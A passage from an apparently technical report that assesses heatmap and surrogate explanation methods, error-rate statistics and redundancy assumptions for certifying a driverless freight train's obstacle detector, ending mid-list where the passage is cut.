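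These points make the randomisation test unsuitable for ranking methods, but they count less against Sixt and colleagues' other findings. Shared irrelevant areas can explain why heatmaps for two classes look alike, but hardly why they are nearly identical. The convergence proof does not use the similarity index. Binder and colleagues' own illustration uses a mixture of rules, with the basic rule near the output, rather than the positive-only rule throughout.

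Recent work supports both sides. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which compared methods including LRP and LIME on satellite and aerial images, notes that random maps can score highly on randomisation tests. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) still counts insensitivity to the weights as a real defect of several methods, and proposes that their maps represent the input information a network uses rather than a score for each input. The maps would then be closer to a cleaned-up copy of the image than to an explanation of the classification.

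*Playing the network backward* suggests that the weakness is in the heatmap itself. It treats LRP as a distribution over paths through the network and compares those distributions directly. This distinguishes trained networks from randomised ones even where their heatmaps look alike, so some of the difference is lost when LRP adds up the paths at each pixel.

### Planting a known cause

If researchers decide what determines the answer, they can check the heatmap against it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) did this with pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another the digit. In each case, heatmaps from guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the answer. This older method, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, had most clearly failed the original randomisation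 test.

A harder version joins four photographs of different classes into a grid and explains one class at a time. A heatmap that ignores the class would put about a quarter of its relevance in the photograph of that class. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 100 grids in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, counting only pixels that stayed important when the image changed slightly. On a ResNet-18, LRP put nearly all of its top 10% of pixels in the correct photograph. Guided backpropagation did worst of the methods that work backwards through the network.

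The two results for guided backpropagation are compatible. A network trained only to name shapes can learn to ignore digits in its lower layers, so even a method that loses information from the upper layers will highlight the shape. In the grid, the lower layers respond to all four photographs, and only the upper layers distinguish the classes.

LRP's performance depends on which propagation rules it uses, so its good result does not contradict Sixt and colleagues. A developer who cites a test of "LRP" should show that the test used the same rules as the heatmaps in the safety case.

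The identification codes on scanned documents served as a natural test of this kind for LIME, and whether LIME found them depended on the choice of segmentation. A railway developer could set up such a test deliberately by training a copy of the detector on images in which every obstacle carries a small marker. Heatmaps that miss the marker would probably also miss an accidental cue of the same size, but finding it would be weaker evidence that they can reveal other kinds of cue, such as the overall brightness of the scene.

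### When the tests disagree

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) used mathematical measures and a study with 166 participants to compare LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores, Grad-CAM helped people most, and trust did not differ between the three. Binder and colleagues had also found that guided backpropagation did well when they removed pixels.

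A method that barely depends on a network's last layers can score best on standard measures, probably because of the test images. Sixt and colleagues point out that the photographs in the usual collections each show one class of object. Any map that outlines the object will then rank useful pixels first, whichever class it is supposed to explain. Camera images of a railway contain rails, signals, masts, vegetation and sometimes an obstacle, so good scores on single-class photographs may not carry over to them.

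Measures of stability can mislead in the same way. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, a random baseline beat every real method on one stability measure for two of the three image collections. On another stability measure, LRP scored near the top and LIME scored lower, as one would expect from LIME's sampling noise. Because a developer can nearly always find a measure on which a preferred method wins, an assessor should ask for the tests and pass marks before seeing any results.

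### Same answer, different heatmap

A heatmap can pass all these tests on ordinary images and still change completely when an image is altered slightly. For example, a ReLU network can compute the brighter of two pixels as its detection score, using ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When x₁ = 1.00 and x₂ = 0.99, the score is 1.00, and LRP's basic rule assigns all of it to x₁. Changing each pixel by 0.01, so that x₁ = 0.99 and x₂ = 1.00, leaves the score at 1.00, but LRP now assigns all of it to x₂.

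Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how to exploit this in full-size networks. They searched for a barely visible change to a photograph that would bring its heatmap close to a chosen target while keeping the network's outputs almost constant. In one example, they gave a picture of a dog the heatmap of a cat. They tested six attribution methods, including LRP with the positive-only rule, on 100 images each with VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. Three other networks gave similar results.

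The images that produce a given score form a surface, and the gradient of the score is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the score. In ReLU networks, the surface has kinks where the direction changes abruptly. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient can turn by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. Their proof covers gradient-based heatmaps in networks with smooth activations.

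One proposed defense is to round off the network's kinks when computing the heatmap. In experiments, this largely restored the original heatmaps, including those from LRP, and required only one extra pass through the network. Someone who knows about the smoothing can still attack the smoothed heatmap, but with less success. The smoothed heatmap also describes a slightly different network from the one on the train.

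A certifier may worry more about the supplier, who provides both the network and its explanations, than about doctored photographs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues from theory that someone can train a model to give almost any explanation without changing its answers on realistic data. LIME is vulnerable to a similar trick because the altered copies it makes of an image do not look like real images. Sixt and colleagues cite a classifier that other researchers built to hide its bias from LIME.

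### Certificates for single pixels

Anani and colleagues' main contribution is a way to guarantee that parts of a heatmap will not change. It works with any attribution method:

1. Add random noise to the image 100 times and compute a heatmap for each noisy copy.
2. In each heatmap, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel as important if a statistical test shows that it would get that mark in more than 75% of all noisy copies. Certify it as unimportant on the same condition, and otherwise abstain.

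A certified pixel is guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to keep its label for every image within a distance R of the original. R is 0.10, which is the noise level, 0.15, times a constant that depends on the 75% threshold. The guarantee applies to the combined map from the noisy copies, not to the ordinary heatmap. It does not depend on the network's internal structure.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and all change equally, a distance of 0.10 lets each change by about 0.00026, or one fifteenth of a brightness step in an ordinary image file. This distance covers the finest sensor noise but not rain on the lens.

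Anani and colleagues tested twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. LRP was the most stable of the methods that work backwards to the input pixels, though they did not run it on the one vision transformer. Most of the other methods in that group had almost no certified pixels. Only RISE, which hides random parts of the image much as LIME does, was more stable overall than LRP. On a ResNet-18, confidence also fell most steeply when they deleted the pixels certified for LRP and RISE.

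Two details limit what an assessor can conclude from these results. At the last layer of the ResNet-18, two methods had very high certification rates because they produced almost the same grid pattern every time, and they located objects no better than chance. The researchers also chose images that two of the networks had classified with high confidence, so that the marked pixels would be evidence for the correct class. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about heatmaps of missed obstacles.

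### Trust regions for surrogate models

A LIME surrogate describes the classifier near one image. To determine how far from the image that description holds, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest box around the image in which the surrogate's output stays close enough to the classifier's. They define fidelity as 1 minus the absolute difference between the two outputs, and in their main experiments they require a fidelity of at least 0.75 everywhere in the box.

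Their program samples points in a box, and if none falls below the threshold it tries a larger one. The guarantee is probabilistic. With Q uniformly random queries, the lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true minimum with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−Q·F)

where F is the chance that a random point in the box has a fidelity within ε of the minimum or lower. If one point in 1,000 is that bad, 10,000 queries give a probability of 0.99995. If only one in a million is, the same effort guarantees just 0.01. Nobody knows F in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the same samples, which are least informative when the bad points are rare.

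In an artificial problem with ten inputs, the correct half-width of the box was 0.1. One search strategy certified a half-width of 0.142 after ten queries and 0.1 after 10,000. The tests on real images used a ResNet50 and a VGG11, with five images from each collection. LIME's regions were typically much wider than those of SHAP, a method that divides the output among features using a formula from game theory.

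A fidelity threshold of 0.75 is loose for a safety argument. If the detector gives "obstacle" 0.6 and the surrogate gives it 0.4, their outputs lead to different braking decisions, but the fidelity is 0.8, still above the threshold. Raising the threshold would shrink the region. At any threshold, fidelity, like R², doesn't take into account what the image actually shows.

### Identical predictions, different reasons

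The example of the two railway lines in the previous section showed that the same heatmaps can accompany different error rates. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove something like the reverse in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. Two models can agree on every measure of their predictions during certification, including accuracy and calibration, and still differ to any degree in how they compute those predictions. After deployment, one can be less accurate than the other by any margin below 50 percentage points.

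The proof uses an input that is always zero during certification. Suppose the train's detector has an infrared channel that was switched off in every test. Detector A ignores the channel, and detector B is identical except for a large weight that turns infrared light into evidence for "no obstacle". Both produce the same output for every test image, so they have the same upper confidence limit on missed obstacles. When the operator switches the channel on, B starts to miss obstacles.

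Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against such failures requires access to its internals. They present the construction as proof that the case can exist, not as a description of typical models. A second theorem covers inputs that are nearly silent. In their check, the models' coverage (how often stated prediction ranges contain the truth) differed by less than 0.005, while the explanation measure differed by about 0.4. The theorem holds for models of any size. The experiments used linear models, neural networks, tree ensembles and classifiers built on frozen language-model features.

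The result supports heatmaps less than the paper's title suggests. The theorem's explanation measure is the slope of the score with respect to each input, compared with a trusted reference. By contrast, LRP's basic rule gives no relevance to an input of zero, and LIME would replace the blank channel with its average, which is also zero, so both would produce identical heatmaps for A and B on every test image. To tell A and B apart, an engineer would have to inspect the weights or switch the channel on.

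The failure also depends on the test images not representing the operational design domain. If they had, some would have had the infrared channel on, and ordinary error counting would have exposed B.

### Proving that a set of pixels is enough

Logic-based methods use proof instead of sampling. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) calls a set of features sufficient if every possible input that shares those feature values gets the same answer. An explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. He considers the use of LIME, SHAP and similar methods in safety-critical work "at best problematic", because they don't guarantee that the features they identify are sufficient.

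The fallen tree from the LIME example shows the difference. The output for "obstacle" was at least 0.8 with the obstacle superpixel on and at most 0.3 with it off. If the detector signals an obstacle when the output exceeds 0.5, the obstacle superpixel is sufficient by itself to trigger the signal. LIME's coefficients do not establish this because they are averages.

Anyone can check all four copies, but for a real image, a program called a verifier has to reason about the network's equations, and in the worst case the time it needs grows exponentially. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) therefore considers only small changes. It guarantees that the predicted class stays the same when all the pixels outside the explanation change at once, each by up to ε.

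The verifier often runs out of time, and older methods then add the undecided pixel to the explanation. De Palma and colleagues sort the pixels into three groups: those proved not to matter, those for which the verifier found a change that alters the answer, and those it could not decide. These are the averages for handwritten digits and for the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

| Network and images | ε | Pixels in explanation | Of these, pixels with a found change of answer | Minutes per image | Minutes with the older definition |
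|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 activations, digits | 0.25 | 255 | 160 | 10 | 45 |
| 230,000 activations, digits | 0.25 | 457 | 207 | 74 | 239 |
| 24,600 activations, photographs | 8/255 | 462 | 210 | 19 | 150 |
| 230,000 activations, photographs | 16/255 | 733 | 467 | 109 | 425 |

The figures for the larger network come from only three images per collection, and those for the smaller one from ten. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the explanation for the larger network covers 58% of the picture, too much to single out the decisive feature. Both networks were also specially trained to resist small changes. Proofs for an ordinary detector that processes full camera frames would be much harder.

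These proofs concern whether the network gives the same answer on the altered image as on the original. The definition doesn't use the true label, so if the detector mistakes a rock for an oil stain, a verifier may prove that it keeps making the mistake however the light varies within the limit. A detector that answered "no obstacle" to every image would miss every obstacle and still get a perfect result, since no pixel would have to stay fixed.

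The proof establishes more when the tester knows the label. If the detector correctly signals an obstacle in a labelled photograph, and a verifier proves that no change up to ε alters the answer, then the detector is right on every such variant that still contains the obstacle. But these variants are all near-copies of one scene. To derive an error rate from such results, the developer would still need to know how often the train will meet similar scenes and how the detector performs on other scenes.

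## How error rates are estimated, and where explanations enter the calculation

Testers can directly measure how often the freight train's detector misses obstacles by showing it labelled pictures of obstacles and counting the misses. Peleska and colleagues turn such a count into a hazard rate for the train. Their method uses explanations when testers decide what counts as an error and when designers argue that the train's redundant detectors fail independently.

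### Counting missed obstacles

Testers run the detector on n independently chosen images that all contain an obstacle. If it misses a share p̂ of them, the upper confidence limit on the true miss probability p is given by

p ≤ p̂ + 1/(2n) + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between p̂ and p in a sample of this size. The factor z sets the confidence level and is 3.09 for 99.9%. The term 1/(2n) corrects for using a smooth normal distribution to approximate a count, which can only be a whole number. The formula gives no lower limit because overestimating the danger does no harm.

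For the first section's example of 12 misses in 300 images, the formula gives the 7.7% limit quoted there. With so few misses, this approximation is slightly too low, and an exact binomial calculation gives 8.8%. The difference disappears in large samples.

Peleska and colleagues want a margin of at most 0.001 above the estimated error probability. For an estimate of p̂ = 0.04 and 99.9% confidence, that requires 367,702 images. A margin of 0.01 would require only about 3,800, because the required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin. Other researchers had calculated that 10¹³ images were necessary for an error probability of 10⁻¹². Peleska and colleagues reject that target, arguing that no training method available in 2023 could guarantee an error probability below 10⁻². Their design is meant to be safe with an error probability of 4%.

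### How much railway data exists

When Peleska and colleagues wrote their report, no public image collection of railway obstacles existed. Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) partly fill this gap with *RailGoerl24*, which contains 12,205 camera frames from a locomotive at a German test centre, with 33,556 boxes drawn around people. They list seven earlier open collections with labelled people and call them relatively small.

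The amateur actors in the frames included children, a person lying on the track and someone in a kangaroo costume. The collection has no night scenes, and the train always moved away from the actors for safety. Only people are labelled, so the frames can't be used to estimate how often a detector misses fallen trees.

The frames are also far from independent, because they come from 61 video sequences, with about 200 frames from each, taken 0.6 seconds apart. Suppose a detector missed a person in 4% of the frames. Treating them as 12,205 independent images gives an upper limit of 4.6%. But if the detector tended to find or miss a person throughout a sequence, the sample would provide only about as much information as 61 independent images, and the limit would be about 12.6%.

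Peleska and colleagues expect developers to reach the required number of images by data augmentation, making altered copies of real ones. These copies have the same weakness as neighbouring video frames, since a thousand versions of one fallen tree provide little evidence of how the classifier will handle a different fallen tree.

### Testing by equivalence class

Peleska and colleagues think the crucial problem with simple counting is that the images may not be independent. Pictures that look varied to a person may all exercise the same parts of the network. They therefore prefer to use the network's internal structure to divide images into equivalence classes.

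They define a function Λ that is zero when the network answers "no obstacle" and positive otherwise. If p₁ to pₖ are the softmax values and pₖ belongs to "no obstacle", then

Λ = ReLU(p₁ − pₖ) + … + ReLU(pₖ₋₁ − pₖ)

With softmax values of 0.2 for "person", 0.1 for "car" and 0.7 for "no obstacle", Λ is 0. With values of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, it is 0.3. Two images of missed obstacles of the same type belong to the same class if a chain of straight-line changes to the pixel values turns one image into the other while Λ stays at zero. The network could miss a grey boulder at noon and a grey boulder at dusk, and the two images could still belong to separate classes. Similar functions define the classes for images in which the network does report an obstacle.

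The test then works as follows:

1. Find the classes that occur in the training and validation images.
2. Draw random test images in batches, each large enough to include every known class at least once.
3. If an image belongs to no known class, add a new class and enlarge the batches.
4. Average the share of missed obstacles over the batches, and use the variation between batches to calculate an upper limit.
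5. Bound the probability of a class that no test image has hit.

Peleska and colleagues lacked railway data, so they illustrate this with invented numbers. They assume ten types of obstacle and at most two types in a picture, which makes 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes, giving 165 classes of missed obstacles and another 165 of false alarms. They also assume that missed obstacles make up 2% of all images, so each missed-obstacle class has a probability of about 0.00012.

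The batch size comes from the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to collect every kind of coupon. Here it takes 52,617 images on average, and 90,000 were always enough in simulations. Five batches of 90,000 make 450,000 images. The batches' miss rates average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.00025, so the upper limit is 0.020 + 7.173 × 0.00025/√5, or about 0.021. The factor 7.173 replaces z because there are only five batches.

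This limit is a share of all images, but only half of the imaginary images contain an obstacle. The risk calculation requires the miss rate among images with an obstacle, which is twice as high, about 4.2%.

Peleska and colleagues bound the probability of undiscovered classes by adding a hypothetical class to the simulation. The class appeared in every batch when its probability was 10⁻⁴ but was missing from one batch in five at 10⁻⁵, so they take 10⁻⁵ as the bound. This roughly agrees with a simple calculation, in which 450,000 random images would include no example of a class with that probability about 1% of the time. For 99.9% confidence the bound would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still negligible compared with 4%.

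The bound adds less protection than it seems to. In a random sample, the simple count already includes misses from classes that nobody has identified. If the sample contains no images of snow, neither the count nor the bound covers snow. The classes are more useful for checking the test set, because testers can see which kinds of miss have only a few examples.

*KI-LOK*, the report of a German project on testing AI for railways, describes a way to derive test cases from the operational design domain. The project modelled the objects in the domain, how they depend on each other and how probable they are, after finding that neither formal methods nor measures of how many neurons a test activates were effective. A program draws test cases from this model, and the testers create them with real pictures or a 3D simulation. Some of the probabilities come from statistics, and others are common-sense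 estimates that still need checking against data. A developer who uses such a model has to state how often the train will meet snow or dusk, and an assessor can challenge the figure.

Peleska and colleagues tested their class-finding program on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The digits represented obstacles, and added images of white noise represented an empty track. The network missed 6 of the 60,000 training images (0.01%) and 52 of the 10,000 test images (0.52%). Testers need images that weren't used in training because the rate can be much higher on them, here by a factor of about fifty. In a shorter run, the program examined 327 test images in 21 seconds and found one digit that the network had classified as noise with high confidence.

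The trial shows that the program can handle a small network. Peleska and colleagues also conclude that the network is suitable for the sensor system of a driverless freight train. That conclusion is hard to accept, because reading digits on a plain background does not test whether a network can find rocks between rails.

### From one channel to a hazard rate

A channel that misses 4% of obstacles is far too unreliable to use alone, so the design has six. Each of three modules contains two channels with separate cameras, and a module reports "no obstacle" only if both of its channels do. The train brakes as soon as the three modules disagree. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it. If they fail independently, the calculation is short:

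1. Both channels in a module miss with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
2. All three modules miss with a probability of 0.0016³, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
3. The train meets an obstacle or conditions such as dense fog twice a day, so the hazard rate is 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is almost 300 times lower than the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷. One module would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, and two would have a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, about twice the tolerable rate. The earlier paper by Gleirscher and colleagues gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, which does not follow from the paper's inputs.

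Gleirscher and colleagues checked the first step with a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states with fixed rates of moving between them. Their model covers one decision from sensing through classification, communication and voting, with a chance of a fault at each stage. Sensor and voter faults had little effect on the module's failure probability, so it is close to the product of the two miss probabilities.

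The calculation treats each encounter with an obstacle as a single decision, but the cameras take many pictures as the train approaches. A later picture may show an obstacle that an earlier one did not, though perhaps too late for the train to stop.

Braking at every disagreement also means that a false alarm from a single module brakes the train. Peleska and colleagues would eventually like the train to continue if two of the three modules agree. An obstacle would then go unnoticed if any two modules missed it, at a rate of about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ if each channel's miss probability is 4%, as currently assumed. That probability would have to fall to about 2.5% to meet the target.

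With the stricter voting rule, the result depends on the sixth power of the miss probability, and any value up to 10.3% is low enough. Even a test of 300 images per channel, with 12 misses and an exact limit of 8.8%, would give a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and pass. The hundreds of thousands of images that Peleska and colleagues ask for therefore change the verdict very little. The verdict depends almost entirely on the assumption that the six channels fail independently.

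That assumption would not be acceptable under the European signalling standard EN 50129, which allows designers to take credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults. A network's mistakes are systematic. Peleska and colleagues acknowledge this and instead use ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO 21448 (safety of intended functions), which let an assessor consider errors from imperfect training.

### Correct answers that count as errors

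Explanations first affect the estimated error rate through a rule in ANSI/UL 4600 that counts a correct answer reached for the wrong reason as an error. Tagiew and colleagues prevented one such wrong reason by leaving their actors' faces unblurred, so that a network could not learn to detect blur instead of people.

The rule can change the verdict on the train. In the test with 12 misses, the detector found the other 288 obstacles. Suppose reviewers examine heatmaps for those 288 and decide that the detector relied on a shadow beside the obstacle in 9 cases. The error count rises to 21 and the estimated error rate to 7%. By the formula above, the upper limit rises from 7.7% to 11.7%, which is more than the 10.3% the design can tolerate.

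If the test images represent the domain, the detector will miss about 4% of obstacles in use. The 7% is higher because it counts those nine as errors, although the detector did find them. It is therefore no longer an estimate of the miss rate, but it includes a safety margin for situations the test may have left out, such as obstacles on an overcast day. How large the margin should be depends on how often the train meets such situations, and heatmaps contain no information about that.

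The rule can only add errors to the count. If an unfaithful heatmap highlights a shadow the detector ignored, the developer is held responsible for an error that did not happen, but if it highlights the obstacle when the detector used the shadow, the count omits a real weakness. LRP's positive-only rule could easily cause such omissions because it tends to mark whatever activates the network. The assessor should therefore settle the method and the review criteria in advance, as with tests of faithfulness.

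Reviewing every image would also be slow. A test with 367,702 images and 4% misses leaves about 353,000 correct answers, which would take one reviewer nearly a thousand hours at ten seconds each. Reviewing a random subset is more practical, and the same confidence formula applies to the share of wrong reasons found in it. The MNIST trial does not show how the rule works in practice, because its 52 critical errors were all missed digits.

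### Different reasons as evidence of independent failure

The second, more ambitious use of explanations is to justify multiplying 0.04 by 0.04, which requires evidence that a miss by one channel does not make a miss by the other more likely. Peleska and colleagues look for this evidence in the image features each channel relies on. They argue that if one channel recognises a vehicle by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille, the two should fail independently.

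They suggest pairing a neural network with conventional image-processing software, or using two networks with different structures and training data. Testers would then check the pair as follows:

1. Run both channels on the same images in the same order.
2. For each answer, mark the pixels that were essential to it, which gives a grid of ones and zeros for each channel.
3. Apply a chi-squared test to see whether the two channels' grids are statistically related.
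4. If they are, retrain the network on other data or change its structure, and repeat the test.

If the test finds no relation, Gleirscher and colleagues infer that the channels miss obstacles independently and multiply their miss probabilities.

The marked pixels come from a method by Youcheng Sun and colleagues, not from LRP or LIME. LRP would not work for the conventional channel because that channel has no network to pass relevance back through. LIME could explain both channels if each produced a numerical score. Its coefficients would then have to be converted to ones and zeros using a threshold, and the choice of threshold could affect the test result.

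A chi-squared test compares the observed counts with those expected if two things were unrelated. For each cell of a table, it divides the squared difference by the expected count, and then adds up the results. Suppose 1,000 test images contain an obstacle, in the left half of the picture 300 times and in the right half 700 times. Two perfect channels always rely on the half with the obstacle. These are the counts, with the expected ones in brackets:

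| | Channel B uses left half | Channel B uses right half |
|---|---|---|
| Channel A uses left half | 300 (90) | 0 (210) |
| Channel A uses right half | 0 (210) | 700 (490) |

The chi-squared value is 1,000, and anything above 10.8 is significant at the 0.1% level. The test therefore finds strong dependence between two channels that never miss an obstacle. Any two channels that base their detections on the obstacle itself will give a similar result. The pair that uses wheels and a grille would also fail the test, since both parts move with the vehicle in the image.

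A chi-squared test also needs categories that recur, but even a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible grids, so almost every grid in the test would be unique. Testers would have to group the grids, as this example does by halves. Neither publication specifies how to group them, and the choice may affect the outcome.

Testers could avoid the problem of location by comparing which part of an obstacle each channel uses, such as a vehicle's wheels or part of its body, such as the grille. But most of the data would still come from successful detections, which make up 96% of the images if a channel misses 4%. Channels that detect vehicles by different parts can still fail for the same reason, for example when dusk makes both the wheels and the grille too dark to see.

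A test that finds no dependence does not prove independence either, because the sample may be too small to reveal it. If two channels each miss 4% of obstacles independently, they will both miss an average of 0.48 images in 300. If they failed together twice as often, the average would be 0.96, and no test on 300 images could reliably tell the two cases apart. With a very large sample, by contrast, even a trivial dependence becomes statistically significant. An assessor needs an upper limit on how often the channels fail together, which a chi-squared test does not provide.

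### When the same images are hard for every channel

Some obstacles are harder to see than others, and that alone can make both channels miss the same images. Suppose 90% of obstacle images are easy and each channel misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each channel misses 31%. Each channel's average miss rate is still 4%. If the channels fail independently among images of equal difficulty, the probability that both miss an image is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.31² = 0.0097, about six times the 0.0016 in the risk calculation.

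In general, if θ is a channel's miss rate in a given kind of situation, and the channels fail independently within each kind, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both channels. Here it is 0.0081, five times the product. It can also be negative if one channel does well where the other does badly. In fog, this is more likely with a camera and radar than with two cameras, and Peleska and colleagues allow for such a pair in their design.

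The consequences for the train are large:

| Assumption about the six channels | Chance that all miss | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All fail independently | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The two in a module always fail together, modules are independent | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One image in ten is hard for all six, as above | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All six always fail together | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |

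Only the first row meets the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷. The second exceeds it by a factor of 53. The third is slightly worse, even though no channel influences another and the average miss rate has not changed. At the rate in the last row, a train would overlook an obstacle about once every 300 hours.

Software engineers met this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system combines their outputs. The method depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986, in what *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) calls the first large-scale experiment. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 24 of their programs failed at least once, and they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis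 traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault.

Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that failures cannot be assumed to be independent. Programmers with similar training or the same reference books tend to misunderstand a task in the same way. Networks trained on similar photographs, labelled by similar people, share a comparable background. Hatton partly repeated the experiment and also found that the programs did not fail independently, but later showed that several versions can still be worth having. In the example with hard images, a second channel cuts the miss rate from 4% to about 1%, a much smaller gain than the one assumed in the risk calculation.

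Programs written by language models follow the same pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. Groups of three versions achieved 43% of the reliability improvement that would be expected if the versions failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44%. When one model wrote all the versions, the figure fell below 30%. These results concern code rather than image classifiers, but they suggest that retraining a network of the same type, one of the remedies Peleska and colleagues offer, may help less than switching to a different technology.

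### Counting joint misses

Within a module, testers can measure the dependence directly by running both channels on the same labelled images and counting how often both miss. In a test of 367,702 images, independent channels would share about 588 misses, and the upper limit on their joint miss probability would be about 0.0018. In the example with hard images, the channels would share about 3,570 misses. The test that Peleska and colleagues already require would reveal this dependence without any explanations.

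Measuring all three modules together takes far more data. At two demands a day, a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means that all six channels may miss the same obstacle at most 1.2 times in a million. To show this with 99.9% confidence, testers would need about 5.8 million independent obstacle images with no joint misses. Having no joint misses on 367,702 images would only show that the hazard rate is below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 16 times the limit.

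No public collection comes close to 5.8 million independent railway images, so a developer will probably have to argue for some of the independence between modules rather than measure it. Explanations can help testers challenge that argument. If heatmaps suggest that several channels all rely on the contrast between an obstacle and the ballast, testers can photograph grey rocks on grey ballast and count how often all the channels miss them at once.

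## Using heatmaps to find classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons

The strongest argument for using heatmaps in certification is that they can expose shortcuts that accuracy figures don't reveal. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the label in the collected images but not in the world. Suppose a film crew left a traffic cone beside every obstacle in the freight train's test images. A detector that had learned to find cones would get a perfect score on the test and then miss obstacles on the open line.

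### The tag in the horse photographs

The best-known example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 classes of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local image patterns statistically and then applies a linear rule. They were almost equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with a horse above images without one, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

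In their LRP heatmaps, the network's relevance lay mostly on the horse and rider, but for some images the older classifier's relevance lay mostly on a line of text in the lower left corner naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed the problem in almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier classified it as a horse.

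For a certifier, these edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap. They showed the dependence directly, so the conclusion holds even if the heatmap used to choose them was not entirely faithful.

Edits can also produce a miss rate for the risk calculation. Suppose 200 of 1,000 obstacle images contain a cone, and the detector misses the obstacle in 40 images, all without cones. Its miss rate is 4%. If testers edit out the cones and the detector then misses 120 of those 200 obstacles, the rate rises to 16%, well above the 10.3% that the train's design can tolerate. All 160 are actual misses, so this figure does not depend on the rule that counts correct answers reached for the wrong reason as errors. Testers should also edit out a similar patch elsewhere in each image to check whether the editing itself causes misses.

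Whether a cue outside the object counts as a shortcut depends on the operational design domain. The older classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Water is a reasonable cue for finding ships at sea but a poor one for finding them in a dry dock. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show a similar dependence on background in a network that identified wolves by the snow around them.

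### Clustering heatmaps across a dataset

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link heatmaps that resemble each other, and divide the resulting web of links into clusters.
4. Choose the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the heatmaps formed four completely separate groups, the first four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would not. With real data, the analyst looks for a large jump.
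5. Inspect examples from each cluster.

SpRAy found four clusters of heatmaps for the older classifier's horse images. In one, the heatmaps marked the horse and rider, and in another, they marked hurdles and other riding equipment. The heatmaps in the remaining two marked the source tag, one cluster for portrait photographs and the other for landscape ones.

The tag probably produced two clusters because it appears in a different place in each format. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it works best for cues that stay in the same place. A timestamp in the corner of the train's camera image would be easy to find this way. A shadow beside an obstacle moves around the frame with the obstacle, so the heatmaps that highlight it might be scattered over many clusters. Cropping the images around the obstacle first could help.

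SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, the classifier whose horse heatmaps had looked sound. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded non-square photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

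### Clustering the errors

A developer who already has a list of errors can cluster those instead. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, did this with IEE, a company that makes sensing systems for cars. Their method, HUDD, has six main steps:

1. Collect the test images that the network misclassified.
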